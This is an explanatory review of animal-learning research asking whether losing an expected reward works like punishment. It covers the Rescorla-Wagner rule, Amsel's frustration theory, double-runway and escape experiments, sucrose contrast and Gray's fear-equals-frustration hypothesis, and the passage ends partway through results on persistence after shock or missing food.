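# Is Losing an Expected Reward the Same as Being Punished? Evidence from Animal Learning

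## What would it mean for a missing reward to equal a punishment?

A hungry rat that has learned to fetch food from a cup whenever a tone sounds will stop going to the cup if the food no longer comes. A rat that gets an electric shock for going to the cup will stop too. Psychologists who study animal learning have argued since the 1950s about how similar the two cases are. On one view, losing an expected reward is a kind of punishment, which changes behaviour because it is unpleasant. On another, the empty cup and the shock both stop the rat from going to the cup, but for different reasons. The argument matters for theories of emotion and for research on anxiety and addiction. A newer version of the question arises in computing, where programmers commonly put reward and harm on a single numerical scale.

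### Four events

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines a reward as anything an animal will work for and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid. Both definitions describe the animal's behavior and leave open what it feels. In laboratories, the usual reward is food. According to *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018), the usual punishers are brief foot shocks, puffs of air, and quinine, which turns a sweet drink bitter. Solomon (1964) added a choice test, in which an animal that can have either the punisher or no stimulus will reject the punisher.

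An experimenter can deliver an event of either kind, or leave it out when the animal expects it. That makes four events.

| | Delivered | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The tone sounds and food drops into the cup | The tone sounds and the cup stays empty |
| Punisher | The light comes on and a shock follows | The light comes on and no shock follows |

Rolls associates a reward with happiness and a punisher with fear. In his account, a lost reward brings frustration or anger if the animal can still do something about it, and sadness if it cannot. Rolls (2013), in *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion*, associates an omitted punisher with relief and gives the example of sailing out of danger. The empty cup and the shock are therefore at opposite corners of the table, because the cup is an omitted reward and the shock is a delivered punisher.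 Many writers nevertheless group them. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) defines negative emotional states as those produced by "punishers or the absence of rewards", and positive ones as those produced by rewards or the absence of punishers.

Omission means that an expected event does not happen. A rat dozing in its home cage gets no food pellets and no shocks, but neither absence need affect it. In *Frustrative nonreward*, Green, Leibenluft and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish plain nonreward, in which the animal neither expects nor gets a reward, from the loss of an expected reward. They also include rewards that arrive late, are smaller than expected or stay out of reach. In *Precis of Frustration Theory*, Amsel (1994) calls anticipation of reward followed by nonreward the "necessary and sufficient" condition for frustration, the state that follows a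 lost reward in his theory. The distinction also applies to punishers, since a rat that has never been shocked has no reason to be relieved when no shock comes.

Early theory did not include expectation. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that "discomfort" weakens the link between a situation and a response, and Texas Christian University's *How it all began*, a timeline of the field, takes the word to cover both missing rewards and aversive events. Two studies from Edward Tolman's laboratory introduced expectation in 1928. As Green and colleagues recount, monkeys that expected a banana but found lettuce, which they would otherwise have eaten, rejected it and sometimes behaved aggressively towards the experimenter. Rats that had been getting wet cereal rejected sunflower seeds. In the 1950s Abram Amsel built a theory on such reactions.

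### What animals learn from signals

Experimenters cannot observe a rat's expectation directly, so they create one through training and infer it from behaviour. They repeatedly follow a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, with food. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) describes experiments in which rats came to put their heads into the food cup during the signal, in anticipation of the food, and a photocell recorded each entry. The stimulus had become an excitor, a signal that predicts that an event will occur. A tone that regularly comes before shock also becomes an excitor, but the rat responds to it by freezing or by no longer pressing a lever for food.

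An inhibitor is a stimulus that predicts that an otherwise expected event will not occur. Ivan Pavlov created inhibitors by mixing two kinds of trial. Food followed stimulus A when it appeared alone, but not when A and B appeared together. His dogs learned to salivate to A, and B came to suppress that salivation. *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* describes two tests that researchers use to distinguish an inhibitor from a neutral stimulus. In the first, they present the inhibitor with another stimulus that predicts the same event, and the response to that other stimulus drops. In the second, they pair the inhibitor with the event itself, and the animal is slow to learn the new relation.

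In extinction, the signal continues but the outcome stops, as happened to the rat with the empty cup. Rescorla and his colleagues gave rats eight such trials a day for 28 days. After about the tenth day, the rats responded to the old food signal no more than to a stimulus that had never been paired with food. The experimenters then presented each of these stimuli together with another, moderately trained food signal. The extinguished signal raised responding a great deal and the never-paired stimulus did not, so at least part of the original learning had survived four weeks of extinction.

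Blocking shows that pairing a signal with an event is not enough for learning. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) studied hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. He measured fear by how much a signal for shock reduced the pressing, on a scale where .50 means no reduction and .00 means no pressing. One group first had 16 trials in which shock followed a noise, then eight in which shock followed the noise and a light together. Another group had only the eight trials with both. When Kamin tested the light alone, the second group almost stopped pressing, with a median score of .05. The group with the earlier noise training scored .45, almost the same as rats that had never had the light paired with shock (.44). The noise already predicted the shock, and the rats learned nothing about the light.

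### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner captured these findings in 1972 with one equation:

change in V = rate × (outcome − total prediction)

V is how strongly a signal predicts an event. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The total prediction is the sum of V across all signals present on that trial. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the outcome minus the total prediction. The rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the animal corrects on each trial.

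The rule explains blocking directly. After the first stage of Kamin's experiment, the noise has a V close to 1 and the light has a V of 0. When the two are then presented together and followed by a shock, which counts as 1, the error is close to 1 − 1 = 0, so the light gains almost no strength. The rule also explains Pavlov's inhibitor. When A, with a V of 1, appears with B and no food follows, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and both signals lose strength. B started at 0, so its V becomes negative. Food still follows A when A appears alone, which restores A's strength. With enough training, A settles at 1 and B at −1, so their sum is 0, which matches the absence of food when they appear together.

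The rule also predicts that signals can weaken even when the usual food follows them, which Pavlov's findings did not suggest. If two signals each have a V of 1 and the experimenter presents them together, followed by the usual single pellet, the total prediction is 2 and the error is 1 − 2 = −1, so both signals should weaken. Rescorla reports that Lattal and Nakajima found this in rats in 1998. The rats made fewer visits to the food cup for a signal treated this way, while visits held steady for a signal left alone. The size of a negative error thus depends on what the animal expected, and it can be as large when food arrives as when it does not.

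Rescorla calls the equation oversimplified and in many ways demonstrably wrong. For instance, it predicts that V falls to 0 in extinction, the value of a signal the animal has never met, and the 28-day experiment contradicts this. But the equation is still the simplest statement of learning from error, and it is precise enough to show where a missing reward and a punisher could and could not be alike.

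### Equal errors, unequal values

Two hypothetical rats both have a learning rate of 0.5. The first has a food signal with a V of 1, and the food stops coming. The second hears a neutral signal, with a V of 0, and then gets a punisher, which is assumed to have a value of −1, as bad as the food is good.

| Trial | Food signal, no food: error | V afterwards | Neutral signal, punisher: error | V afterwards |
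|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

The two rats have the same error on every trial, because each rat's prediction starts one unit above the outcome and closes half of the remaining gap each time. Someone who recorded only the errors could not tell which rat had lost its food and which had been shocked. But the values the rats learn stay one unit apart. The signal's value falls towards 0, which predicts nothing, for the rat that lost its food, and towards −1, which predicts harm, for the rat that was shocked.

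Scoring a shock as −1 is a large added assumption. Pineño (2004), in *Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans*, points out that in the original rule the outcome is 1 if the event being predicted occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If a rat expects food and gets a shock instead, the outcome is 0, and the shock makes no difference to what the rat learns about food. On a signed scale, where food is 1 and shock is −1, the same trial gives an error of −1 − 1 = −2, twice the error from an empty cup.

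Pineño tested this with fourteen students playing a computer game. They saw one of two coloured lights and then loaded imaginary refugees onto trucks, and the number loaded measured their response. After either light, the truck got through on half of the trials, and the player won a point for each refugee. On the other half, one light led to a closed road and no change in the score, while the other led to a mine and the loss of a point for each refugee aboard. Reward followed the two lights equally often, so the original rule gives them the same V. But from the third trial onwards, players loaded fewer refugees on most trials after the light that sometimes meant a mine. A signed scale fits this result better because it predicts values of about 0.5 for the closed-road light, halfway between 1 and 0, and about 0 for the mine light, halfway between 1 and −1.

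The result is weaker evidence about learning than it looks, because every extra refugee raised the possible loss. A player who expected reward equally after both lights would still have had good reason to load fewer refugees after one of them. Pineño also notes a problem with any comparison of this type, which is that replacing the reward with a punisher also removes the reward, so the animal or person experiences the punisher and the missing reward together.

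### Three claims of equivalence

People who call a missing reward equivalent to a punisher may be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that the two events affect what an animal does in the same way. Evidence for this is easy to find. In *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain for encoding sensory cues* (2021), mice licked for a reward after each of three tones. The experimenters then kept the reward for one tone, withheld it for another, and shocked the tongue when mice licked after the third. Licking after both of the last two tones started high, but within a few sessions it fell to about 40% of trials for the tone without reward and about 25% for the tone with shock.

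The shock's larger effect is only a weak objection to equating the two, since a milder shock might have had a smaller effect. The 2024 study *Effects of reproductive experience on cost-benefit decision making in female rats* used a task that lets rats weigh a missing reward against a punishment. One lever gives a food pellet only some of the time. The other always gives the pellet but sometimes adds a mild footshock. The experimenters vary the risks from 0 to 75%. If a rat chose the two levers equally often at some setting, the two risks would carry equal weight in its choices, but the reasons could still be quite different.

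A bolder claim is that one event can replace the other in learning, so that what an animal has learned about lost food carries over to shock. On the signed scale, an inhibitor for food ends training with a V of −1, and so does an excitor for a punisher worth −1. If V is all that the animal retains from training, the two signals should be interchangeable, even though the first was never followed by shock and the second was never followed by the loss of expected food. Experimenters have tested this by checking whether a signal for no food blocks learning about a new signal for shock. This is a form of transreinforcer blocking, in which the first signal is trained with a different outcome from the second.

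The remaining claim is that a missing reward and a punishment work through the same internal mechanism, whether that is described as an emotion, a motivational system or a set of neurons. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a popular version, in which every sort of punisher, including the removal of a reward, engages a single aversive system that holds back the pursuit of rewards. They see some evidence for this version but call the equivalence "poorly understood". The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray argued that learned fear and learned frustration are functionally equivalent in animals. Amsel rejected the claim that fear equals frustration, though he accepted that both states disrupt behaviour and can make an animal more persistent later on. His position is consistent because two different states can share effects.

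A result can therefore support one of these claims without supporting another. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* (2024) compared the risk of losing a reward with the risk of an air puff. Either risk can discourage an animal from acting, but the experimenters interpreted the air puff as a punisher for acting and thought the omitted reward was better understood as a reinforcer for doing nothing. They suspect that the brain codes the two differently.

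Similar effects can also mislead in the other direction, because a punisher may work by signaling a missing reward. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that a shock may stop a rat from pressing a lever because it has come to signal that presses will earn no food, rather than because it hurts. If the shock has instead come to signal that food is available, it can make the rat press more.

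## Is the loss of an expected reward unpleasant to an animal?

Abram Amsel believed that losing an expected reward is unpleasant to an animal. He developed the idea while trying to explain extinction, in which an animal stops responding after the food stops. Clark Hull, then a leading theorist of learning, attributed extinction to two kinds of inhibition, one resembling fatigue and the other learned. In *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"*, Amsel recalls telling a conference in 1951 that this account was incomplete because the animal also learns to anticipate frustration. After a leading theoretical journal promptly rejected an extended version of the talk, Amsel, who had recently left graduate school, decided he needed an experiment.

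Experimenters can test whether a rat responds to losing an expected reward as it does to things it dislikes, though no experiment can show what the rat feels. For example, they can test whether the loss agitates the rat and whether the rat will work to get away from a reminder of the loss.

### Amsel's theory

Suppose a hungry rat runs down an alley and finds food in the box at the end. After enough trials, the alley and the box lead the rat to expect food. One day the box is empty. The rat reacts with what Amsel called primary frustration, an unlearned and unpleasant emotional response that soon fades. Its strength depends on the gap between the food the rat expected and the food it found.

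Because the rat sees the alley and the box while it is frustrated, they come to evoke a form of frustration in advance through ordinary Pavlovian conditioning. Amsel called this anticipatory frustration. The rat now tends to approach the box because running there has led to food, but also tends to avoid it because running there has led to frustration. If the food never returns, the rat eventually stops running. If the food returns on some trials, the rat can learn to run despite the frustration it anticipates. This was Amsel's explanation of why animals with irregular rewards persist longer in extinction.

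This theory predicts that primary frustration adds to the animal's drive and makes whatever it does next more vigorous. It also predicts that the animal wants to end anticipatory frustration, and so learns to get away from the signals that evoke it.

### The double runway

Amsel tested the prediction about vigour with Jacqueline Roussel, an undergraduate at Newcomb College. They joined two runways end to end, so that the goal box of the first was also the start box of the second. At first, hungry rats found food in both goal boxes on every trial. Then Amsel and Roussel left the first box empty on a random half of the trials, while the second box always held food. The rats ran down the second runway faster after an empty first box than after a full one, and this difference became known as the frustration effect.

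Bower (1962), in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, measured how the effect depends on the size of the loss. He gave ten rats eight pellets in the first box on every trial for 33 days and then varied the number on test trials. With no pellets in the box, the rats ran down the next runway 26% faster than they did after the usual eight. Smaller losses produced smaller increases in all ten rats, which ran fastest after 0 pellets and progressively slower after 1, 4, 6 and 8. The effect also grows with experience of reward. Stimmel and Adams, in *The magnitude of the frustration effect*, measured a larger increase in rats that had found food in the first box 75 times than in rats that had found it 35 times.

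These results fit Amsel's theory, but the effects of eating could also explain them. In 1957 John Seward and his colleagues pointed out that a rat that has just eaten may be a little less hungry and therefore slower. The double runway compares running after food with running after no food, so a difference could mean either that missing the food speeds rats up or that eating it slows them down. Bower's graded results have the same weakness, because the rats that lost more pellets had also eaten less. When he put 12 or 16 pellets in the box instead of eight, the rats ran more slowly than usual, as they should if eating slows them down. Bower replied that hunger should fall over the day's six trials and the effect should shrink with it, but the effect was about as large on the last trial as on the first. That is a good argument against a lasting loss of hunger, but it does not rule out a brief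 slowing that wears off before the next trial.

In 1959, Allan Wagner added a control group of rats that were never fed in the first box. These rats had no expected reward to lose there and no meal to slow them down, so their speed in the second runway served as a baseline. He fed the other rats in the first box on every trial at first, and later on half of the trials. These rats ran faster than the control group after finding the box empty, and at about the same speed after finding food. This suggests that they ran faster after an empty box because the expected food was missing, rather than because eating slowed them down on the other trials.

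According to *Reexamining the frustration effect in rats* (Stout, Boughner and Papini, 2003), most later researchers cited Wagner's result as a reason not to use control groups. That was premature, because experiments with the same control did not always find that omitting the reward made rats run faster.

### Food as a cue to slow down

In *Temporal Effects of Reinforcement*, Staddon (1970) made the most thorough attack on the frustration effect. He argued that disappointment was not the only difference between Wagner's groups. Rats that never find food in the first box also run towards it more slowly, and may therefore be slower to leave it.

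Staddon's own explanation did not involve frustration. He started from fixed-interval schedules, in which an animal earns food with its first response after a set time, such as a minute. Pigeons and rats on these schedules pause after each delivery, because food has become a cue that no more is due for a while, and then respond faster and faster. A blackout is only partly like a delivery of food, so if the experimenter replaces one delivery with a blackout of the same length, the animal pauses less. It responds more in the next interval than it would after food, which looks like a frustration effect.

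But if the food fails to arrive and nothing signals its absence, the animal keeps responding at full speed, and responds more than it does after the blackout. The blackout therefore slows the animal down, and seems to speed it up only because food slows it down more.

This account predicts that if food is a cue to speed up, omitting it will leave the animal slower. Staddon arranged such a case with five pigeons. For the first minute after each delivery of grain, the birds earned more grain by pecking a key. After that minute, they earned it only by not pecking for at least ten seconds. They learned to peck quickly after grain and then to stop. Staddon then replaced some deliveries with blackouts. When a bird had earned the grain by not pecking, it then pecked an average of 70.7 times a minute after grain and 35.5 times a minute after a blackout. If omitting the grain had caused an emotion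 that energised the birds, they should have pecked faster after a blackout.

The result is convincing for pigeons, but pigeons may not be suitable animals for testing the argument. Stout and colleagues report later experiments in which pigeons did not speed up after omission, even in the usual arrangement. The pigeons' frustration effect came entirely from slowing down after food, so rats need to be tested separately.

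### Separating the two effects in rats

One way to run such a test is to compare animals that have eaten the same amount but expected different amounts. The early results conflicted. Staddon cites an experiment in which rats were trained with either 10 or 2 pellets in the first box, and later all received 2. Both groups then ran equally fast, although only the first group was getting less than before. In 1967 Peckham and Amsel trained rats to expect 8 pellets in a box of one colour and 2 in a box of another, then left each box empty on half of its trials. In their first experiment, the rats ran only slightly faster after losing 8 pellets than after losing 2, a difference that could have been due to chance. A second experiment with nearly the same design found a statistically significant difference, but Staddon noted that it came mostly from half of the rats.

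Dudley and Papini (1997), in *Amsel's frustration effect*, also objected that the original experiments compared rats that had eaten different amounts. In two studies, they compared behaviour after a surprising omission of food with behaviour after an expected one. The rats had just gone without food in both cases, so a pause after eating could not explain a difference. They responded more vigorously after surprising omissions. An earlier experiment of this type did not find this difference, but its trials were only 5 seconds apart, while Dudley and Papini left an average of 90 seconds. In his doctoral research, Steven Stout left 30 seconds between trials and fed two groups of rats on half of them. For one group, a light showed which trials would end in food. The other group pressed a lever about two-thirds more often after an omission than the group that could predict it.

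Another way is to lengthen the delay before the next response. If omission speeds rats up, food slows them down, and both effects fade within seconds, a longer delay should make rats slower after omission and faster after food. Stout and colleagues tried this with eight rats. The rats pressed a lever that delivered a pellet on half of the trials, and the lever then withdrew. It came back after 2 or 20 seconds, and the experimenters counted presses over the next five seconds, before any new food could arrive.

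| Delay before the lever came back | Presses per minute after omission | Presses per minute after food |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 39.1 | 20.0 |
| 20 seconds | 31.1 | 31.0 |

After 20 seconds, the outcome of the last trial no longer affected how fast the rats pressed. If their neutral rate is about 31 presses a minute, then at 2 seconds omission had raised the rate by about 8 presses a minute and food had lowered it by about 11. Amsel and his critics were both partly right, but most of the frustration effect in these rats was a slowing after food.

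The evidence for each effect is weaker than the table suggests. The fall after omission was statistically significant, but the rise after food was not. The same was true when the experimenters repeated the test with delays of 2, 4, 8 and 20 seconds. In a third experiment, with twenty rats, only the rise after food was significant. Other laboratories have also had mixed results. In 1975 Dickinson and Scull found only the slowing after food, and Cole and Van Fleet, in *The frustration effect as a function of interoceptive and exteroceptive cues*, found neither effect. Omission probably does make rats more vigorous for a few seconds, at least when trials are well spaced.

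The rat's faster running does not show that the empty box is unpleasant. Bower suggested that expecting food is exciting and that eating ends the excitement. If the rat finds no food, the excitement lasts into the next runway and adds to the expectation of the food at its end. On this account, the rat runs faster because it is still eager, and nothing bad has happened to it. The double runway cannot distinguish eagerness from distress, because the rat runs towards food in either case.

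### Escaping from a reminder of lost food

A better test lets the rat escape to a place without food. In 1963, Wagner let rats jump over a hurdle to get away from a stimulus that had accompanied an omitted reward. They jumped faster than control rats that had not experienced the stimulus and the omission together. But Senkowski and Vogel (1976) point out in *Effects of number of CS-US pairings on the strength of conditioned frustration* that the rats escaping the stimulus did not get faster with practice. The difference arose because the control rats slowed down. The stimulus evidently made rats more active, but Wagner had not shown that getting away from it rewarded them.

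Helen Daly improved the method in the following years, and Senkowski and Vogel used her version. They placed hungry rats in a white box 45 times, each time with a cup of wet mash. They then put some of the rats back in the box 10, 20 or 40 times, for ten seconds each time, with the cup empty and a bright lamp on. On the test trials, the cup was again empty and the lamp came on as a door opened. The rat could jump over a low hurdle into an adjacent grey box, which turned the lamp off. Other groups went through the same procedure without the lamp.

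On the first day of testing, rats that had seen the lamp with the empty cup 10 or 20 times jumped faster and faster over the 15 trials. Rats that had found the cup empty equally often without the lamp became slower. A learner gets faster when its response is rewarded, and the only reward for jumping was escape from the lamp and the box.

Rats jumped faster the more often the lamp had been paired with the empty cup, up to 20 pairings, but they jumped more slowly after 40 pairings than after 20. Senkowski and Vogel explain this with Amsel's theory. Each visit to the empty cup gives the rat another chance to connect the lamp with frustration, but it also weakens the rat's expectation of food. By the fortieth visit, the rat expects little food, so the empty cup causes little frustration and the lamp has less effect. The same explanation fits the rats that first met the lamp and the empty cup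 together on the test trials. They were still getting faster on the second day, when the groups with earlier pairings were slowing down.

The rats may have just disliked the bright lamp itself. Senkowski and Vogel argue against this because the groups with and without the lamp started at similar speeds, and because rats with 40 pairings did not learn to jump even though their lamp was just as bright. Their argument is reasonable, but the rats with 40 pairings had also had the most time to get used to the lamp.

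A more serious objection is that the rats may not be learning to escape. Sutey argued in a thesis that frustration directly provokes certain actions, and that those it regularly provokes become attached to the stimuli present at the time. A frustrated rat might jump because it is agitated, then jump again when it sees the lamp, even though it gains nothing from the lamp going off. An experimenter could distinguish this from escape by comparing rats whose jumps turn off the lamp with rats whose jumps leave it on. Even so, the most direct evidence that losing food is unpleasant to rats is that they learn to leave a place where they used to eat.

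### Refusing a smaller reward

Animals can also react to losing only part of an expected reward. According to the timeline from Texas Christian University, Leo Crespi reported in 1942 that rats in a runway reacted to a change in the amount of their reward. Psychologists call it successive negative contrast when a reward shrinks and the animal's response falls below that of animals that only ever had the smaller reward.

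In the procedure that Green and colleagues describe, hungry rats drink a 32% sucrose solution for five minutes in each of ten sessions. In the eleventh session they get a 4% solution, which is still sweet and which they would normally drink. They drink much less of it than rats that have had 4% all along, but over the next few sessions their drinking recovers to the other group's level.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule alone does not explain why the shifted rats drink less than rats that had always had the 4% solution. Suppose that the 32% solution is worth 1 and the 4% solution is worth 0.5. Under the rule, the value the rat expects falls from 1 towards 0.5 but never below it, so a rat that was only correcting its prediction should drink at least as much as a rat that had always had 4%. Something else must make the weaker solution less attractive for a while, and Amsel's frustration would do so.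 In 1982 Helen Daly and J. T. Daly published a mathematical model that combined the rule with his theory.

A rat might also drink less because it is busy looking for the better solution. Green and colleagues report that animals explore more after a loss, and they think frustration may serve to break an animal's attachment to a place that is no longer rewarding. But searching cannot easily explain an experiment with two levers. One lever signalled 12 pellets and the other signalled 2, and rats offered both preferred the 12-pellet lever. After the experimenters reduced that lever's reward to 2 pellets, the rats came to prefer the lever that had always signalled 2, even though the rewards were now equal. The rats may have valued the reduced lever less than its 2 pellets warranted, or they may have valued the other lever more by comparison. Green and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

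Contrast also depends on hunger, and disappears in rats that have had enough to eat. Sated rats with a history of 32% sucrose drink no less of the weaker solution than sated rats without it. Green and colleagues describe the hungry rat as being in conflict, since it needs the sugar but dislikes the disappointing solution. If satiety removed only the need for sugar, the remaining dislike should make rats with that history drink less. Green and colleagues suggest that the weaker solution is no longer aversive enough to a sated rat to produce a conflict, which would mean that a lost reward is unpleasant only while the animal still wants it.

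### Stress and attack

Animals that lose an expected reward also show bodily signs of stress. Green and colleagues list increases in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats. Excitement can also raise heart rate and breathing, so experiments that alter the stress response are more useful than measurements of it. Rats usually respond more vigorously in the first session of extinction, and removing the adrenal glands, which produce corticosterone, abolished this increase. Rats given corticosterone just after their first session with the weaker sucrose took longer to recover from the contrast, perhaps because the hormone strengthened an unpleasant memory.

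Unrelated stress strengthens an animal's reaction to losing a reward. In one experiment, restraining rats before switching them to a weaker sucrose solution made them drink less of it, but restraint had no effect on rats whose sucrose stayed the same. Injecting an irritant into the foot also strengthened the reaction to a reduced reward. The effects of lost reward and physical discomfort seem to add up, which suggests that the loss is itself unpleasant and not only information about food.

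Animals may also attack when an expected reward is missing. In a 1966 experiment, pigeons pecked a key for food in alternating periods with and without reward. When the food stopped, they attacked another pigeon in the box, or a stuffed one, and they attacked less when they had not been deprived of food. Squirrels that had learned to open a box for food bit the box and flicked their tails when they found it empty or locked. Rats in a double runway attacked another rat more on trials without food.

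However, losing a reward does not always make animals more aggressive. Freidin and Mustaca (2004) report that male rats fight less after a switch to a less preferred reward and after extinction of drinking. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which males that dominated a cage-mate drank 32% sucrose for ten sessions and then found only water. Immediately afterwards, they were less aggressive towards the same cage-mate than before. Nobody has established why losing a reward provokes attack in some experiments and reduces it in others. The experiments differ in whether the animal had worked for the reward and whether it lost the reward once or many times.

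These signs may not all be symptoms of one state. Pigeons attack when food stops, but omission does not seem to make them respond faster. Stout and colleagues add that a reduced reward disrupts behaviour abruptly in many mammals, but only gradually or not at all in non-mammalian vertebrates. Evidence that rats find a loss unpleasant may therefore be of little use for judging whether birds or fish do.

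### Would a punisher pass the same tests?

Rats will learn a response to get away from a signal for shock, so the signal passes the escape test. Senkowski and Vogel accordingly describe anticipatory frustration as a learned motive "like fear". If a punisher is anything an animal will work to escape or avoid, the hurdle experiments suggest that an empty cup is a punisher for a hungry rat that expected food.

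Punishers also cause stress, and pain and restraint are standard ways of producing it in the laboratory. The evidence on attack is mixed. Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, report that electric shock provokes attack in several species of mammal, but pigeons that readily peck a stuffed pigeon when food stops do not seem to attack it when they are shocked. The drop in fighting among male rats also has a parallel, since Green and colleagues note that rats become less aggressive after shocks they cannot escape.

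The double runway provides little evidence about punishers. Staddon proposed giving rats both food and a mild shock in the first box and then leaving out one or both. According to him, frustration theory predicts that rats will run fastest when they get the shock without the food, because both the shock and the missing food are unpleasant. His own theory predicts that they will run at least as fast when both are left out. But faster running would not prove that the shock was unpleasant, just as it does not prove that an empty box is.

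Losing an expected reward differs most from punishment in successive negative contrast, where rats drink less of a 4% sucrose solution because they are used to a sweeter one. Adding quinine to the solution would also make rats drink less, even if they had never tasted anything sweeter. The unpleasantness of a lost reward depends on what the animal expected and whether it still wants the reward. A rat's reaction to weak sucrose fades within days as its expectation adjusts, and forty visits to an empty cup undid most of what had been learned in twenty visits. A shock hurts whether or not the animal has had something better before, and a lamp that had come before forty shocks would still frighten a rat that no longer expected food.

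## Are frustration and fear the same state?

A lost reward and a shock may be unpleasant for different reasons and still put an animal in the same state. In 1967, Jeffrey Gray proposed the hypothesis "fear = frustration", which equated the fear of a coming shock with Amsel's anticipatory frustration. Gray treated both reactions as parts of one state, anxiety, produced by a single brain system that he called the behavioural inhibition system. When the animal meets a signal for a shock or a lost reward, this system stops what the animal is doing and makes it more aroused and attentive. Corr (2013) explains in *Approach and Avoidance Behaviour* that the theory had a companion hypothesis for pleasant states, "hope = relief".

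If Gray was right, a rat that has learned to put up with missing food should be better at putting up with shock. An animal that reacts strongly to one event should react strongly to the other, and a drug that calms one reaction should calm both. Each prediction has some support. But two states that were only similar could also produce these results, so the details of the experiments matter.

### Why irregular rewards make animals persist

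The first prediction relies on the well-known partial reinforcement extinction effect. Rats that find food at the end of a runway on only half of the trials keep running longer after the food stops than rats that found it on every trial. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite. Under the rule, V ends training near 1 for a signal that always leads to food and near 0.5 for a signal that leads to food half of the time. In extinction, both signals lose the same fraction of their V on each trial. The signal that always led to food should therefore keep the higher V, and the animal should respond to it for longer.

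Amsel argued that these rats have learned to run despite the frustration they anticipate. Running while frustrated sometimes leads to food, so frustration gradually becomes a signal for food. A rat that always found food has not learned this, so in extinction its frustration only drives it away from the box.

This is a case of counterconditioning, an idea Amsel took from Pavlov. Green and colleagues recount that Pavlov repeatedly shocked dogs on the leg and then fed them. The dogs came to salivate at the shock instead of pulling the leg away.

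Amsel's account also predicts that, after regular rewards, a rat that has lost a large meal should be more frustrated than one that has lost a small meal, and should give up sooner. After irregular rewards, the rat that has lost the large meal should keep running longer, because it has had more practice at running while very frustrated and a larger reward for doing so. An experiment by Roberts confirmed both predictions. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, counts this among the theory's strongest successes.

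E. J. Capaldi proposed a rival account that does not involve emotion. A rat that found no food on one trial remembers this at the start of the next. If the next trial ends in food, that memory becomes a signal for food. During extinction, the rat starts trials with the same memory, so it keeps running. A rat that found food on every training trial has not learned this signal, so it stops running sooner.

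Capaldi, Godbout and Ziff tested the theories by giving rats only two to five trials before extinction. Rats that had missed food on some of those trials still persisted longer. Hug estimated that rats need about eight rewarded trials before a missing reward frustrates them, so these rats should not yet have been frustrated. But this argument depends on Hug's estimate. Hug inferred frustration from whether a missing reward changed how vigorously the rats behaved, and double-runway experiments have shown how unreliable that measure is.

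Papini and colleagues argue that when trials are seconds or a few minutes apart, a trace of the last outcome can carry over to the next trial and guide the animal's behavior without any emotion.

Neither theory easily explains an experiment that Robert Rescorla reported in 1999. In the same sessions, his pigeons saw some signals that always led to food and others that did so only sometimes. Any frustration or memory of missing food would carry over from one trial to the next, whichever signal came up, and so should have prolonged responding to all the signals equally. Yet the pigeons kept responding longer to the signals that had only sometimes led to food, and other researchers have since found the same in rats.

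In *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) propose that an animal rewarded irregularly learns to withhold its response to a particular signal. It then has less to learn in extinction, so its behaviour changes more slowly. They trained pigeons to peck a key when a coloured rectangle appeared. Two of the colours led to food on a quarter of the trials. With one of them, the key was missing whenever no food was due, so the birds could never peck without being rewarded. In extinction, the birds persisted longer only with the other colour.

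The birds had gone without food equally often after both colours, so on Amsel's account they should have persisted with both. But with one colour, the key was missing whenever there was no food, so pecking it always produced food. Another possible explanation is that the birds treated the key and that colour together as a signal that pecking would always produce food.

Irregular rewards can therefore make an animal persist for several reasons, some of which involve no emotion. This makes persistence weaker evidence that frustration and fear are the same emotional state.

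### From missing food to shock, and back

In 1964, R. T. Brown and Allan Wagner used persistence to compare the two events directly. They trained three groups of hungry rats to run down an alley. One group found food on every trial, and another found it on half of the trials. The third group found food every time but also got a shock on half of the trials, weak at first and then gradually stronger. Half of each group then went through extinction, while the other half got both food and shock on every trial. Both tests measured how well the rats kept up their running.

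Rats that had sometimes found no food in training persisted more under shock than control rats, which had always found food and never been shocked. Rats that had been shocked in training also persisted longer in extinction than the controls. The transfer was incomplete in both directions. The rats trained with missing food persisted longer than the rats trained with shock in extinction, but less when every trial brought a shock.

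Other researchers read the result as evidence that fear and anticipatory frustration are functionally similar. In *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, Linden (1976) asked how the transfer depends on the shock. In the experiment, 84 rats ran for a food pellet six times a day, with ten minutes between trials. After four days with food on every trial, most of the rats began to have two, three or four bad trials a day. On a bad trial, some rats found an empty cup, and others got a tenth of a second of shock, at 150 or 175 volts, just after picking up the pellet. A control group of 12 rats still got food on every trial and no shock. Ten days later, Linden stopped the food for all the rats.

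All nine groups with bad trials persisted longer than the control group. The table ranks them from most persistent (1) to least (9).

| Bad trials a day | Empty cup | 150-volt shock | 175-volt shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

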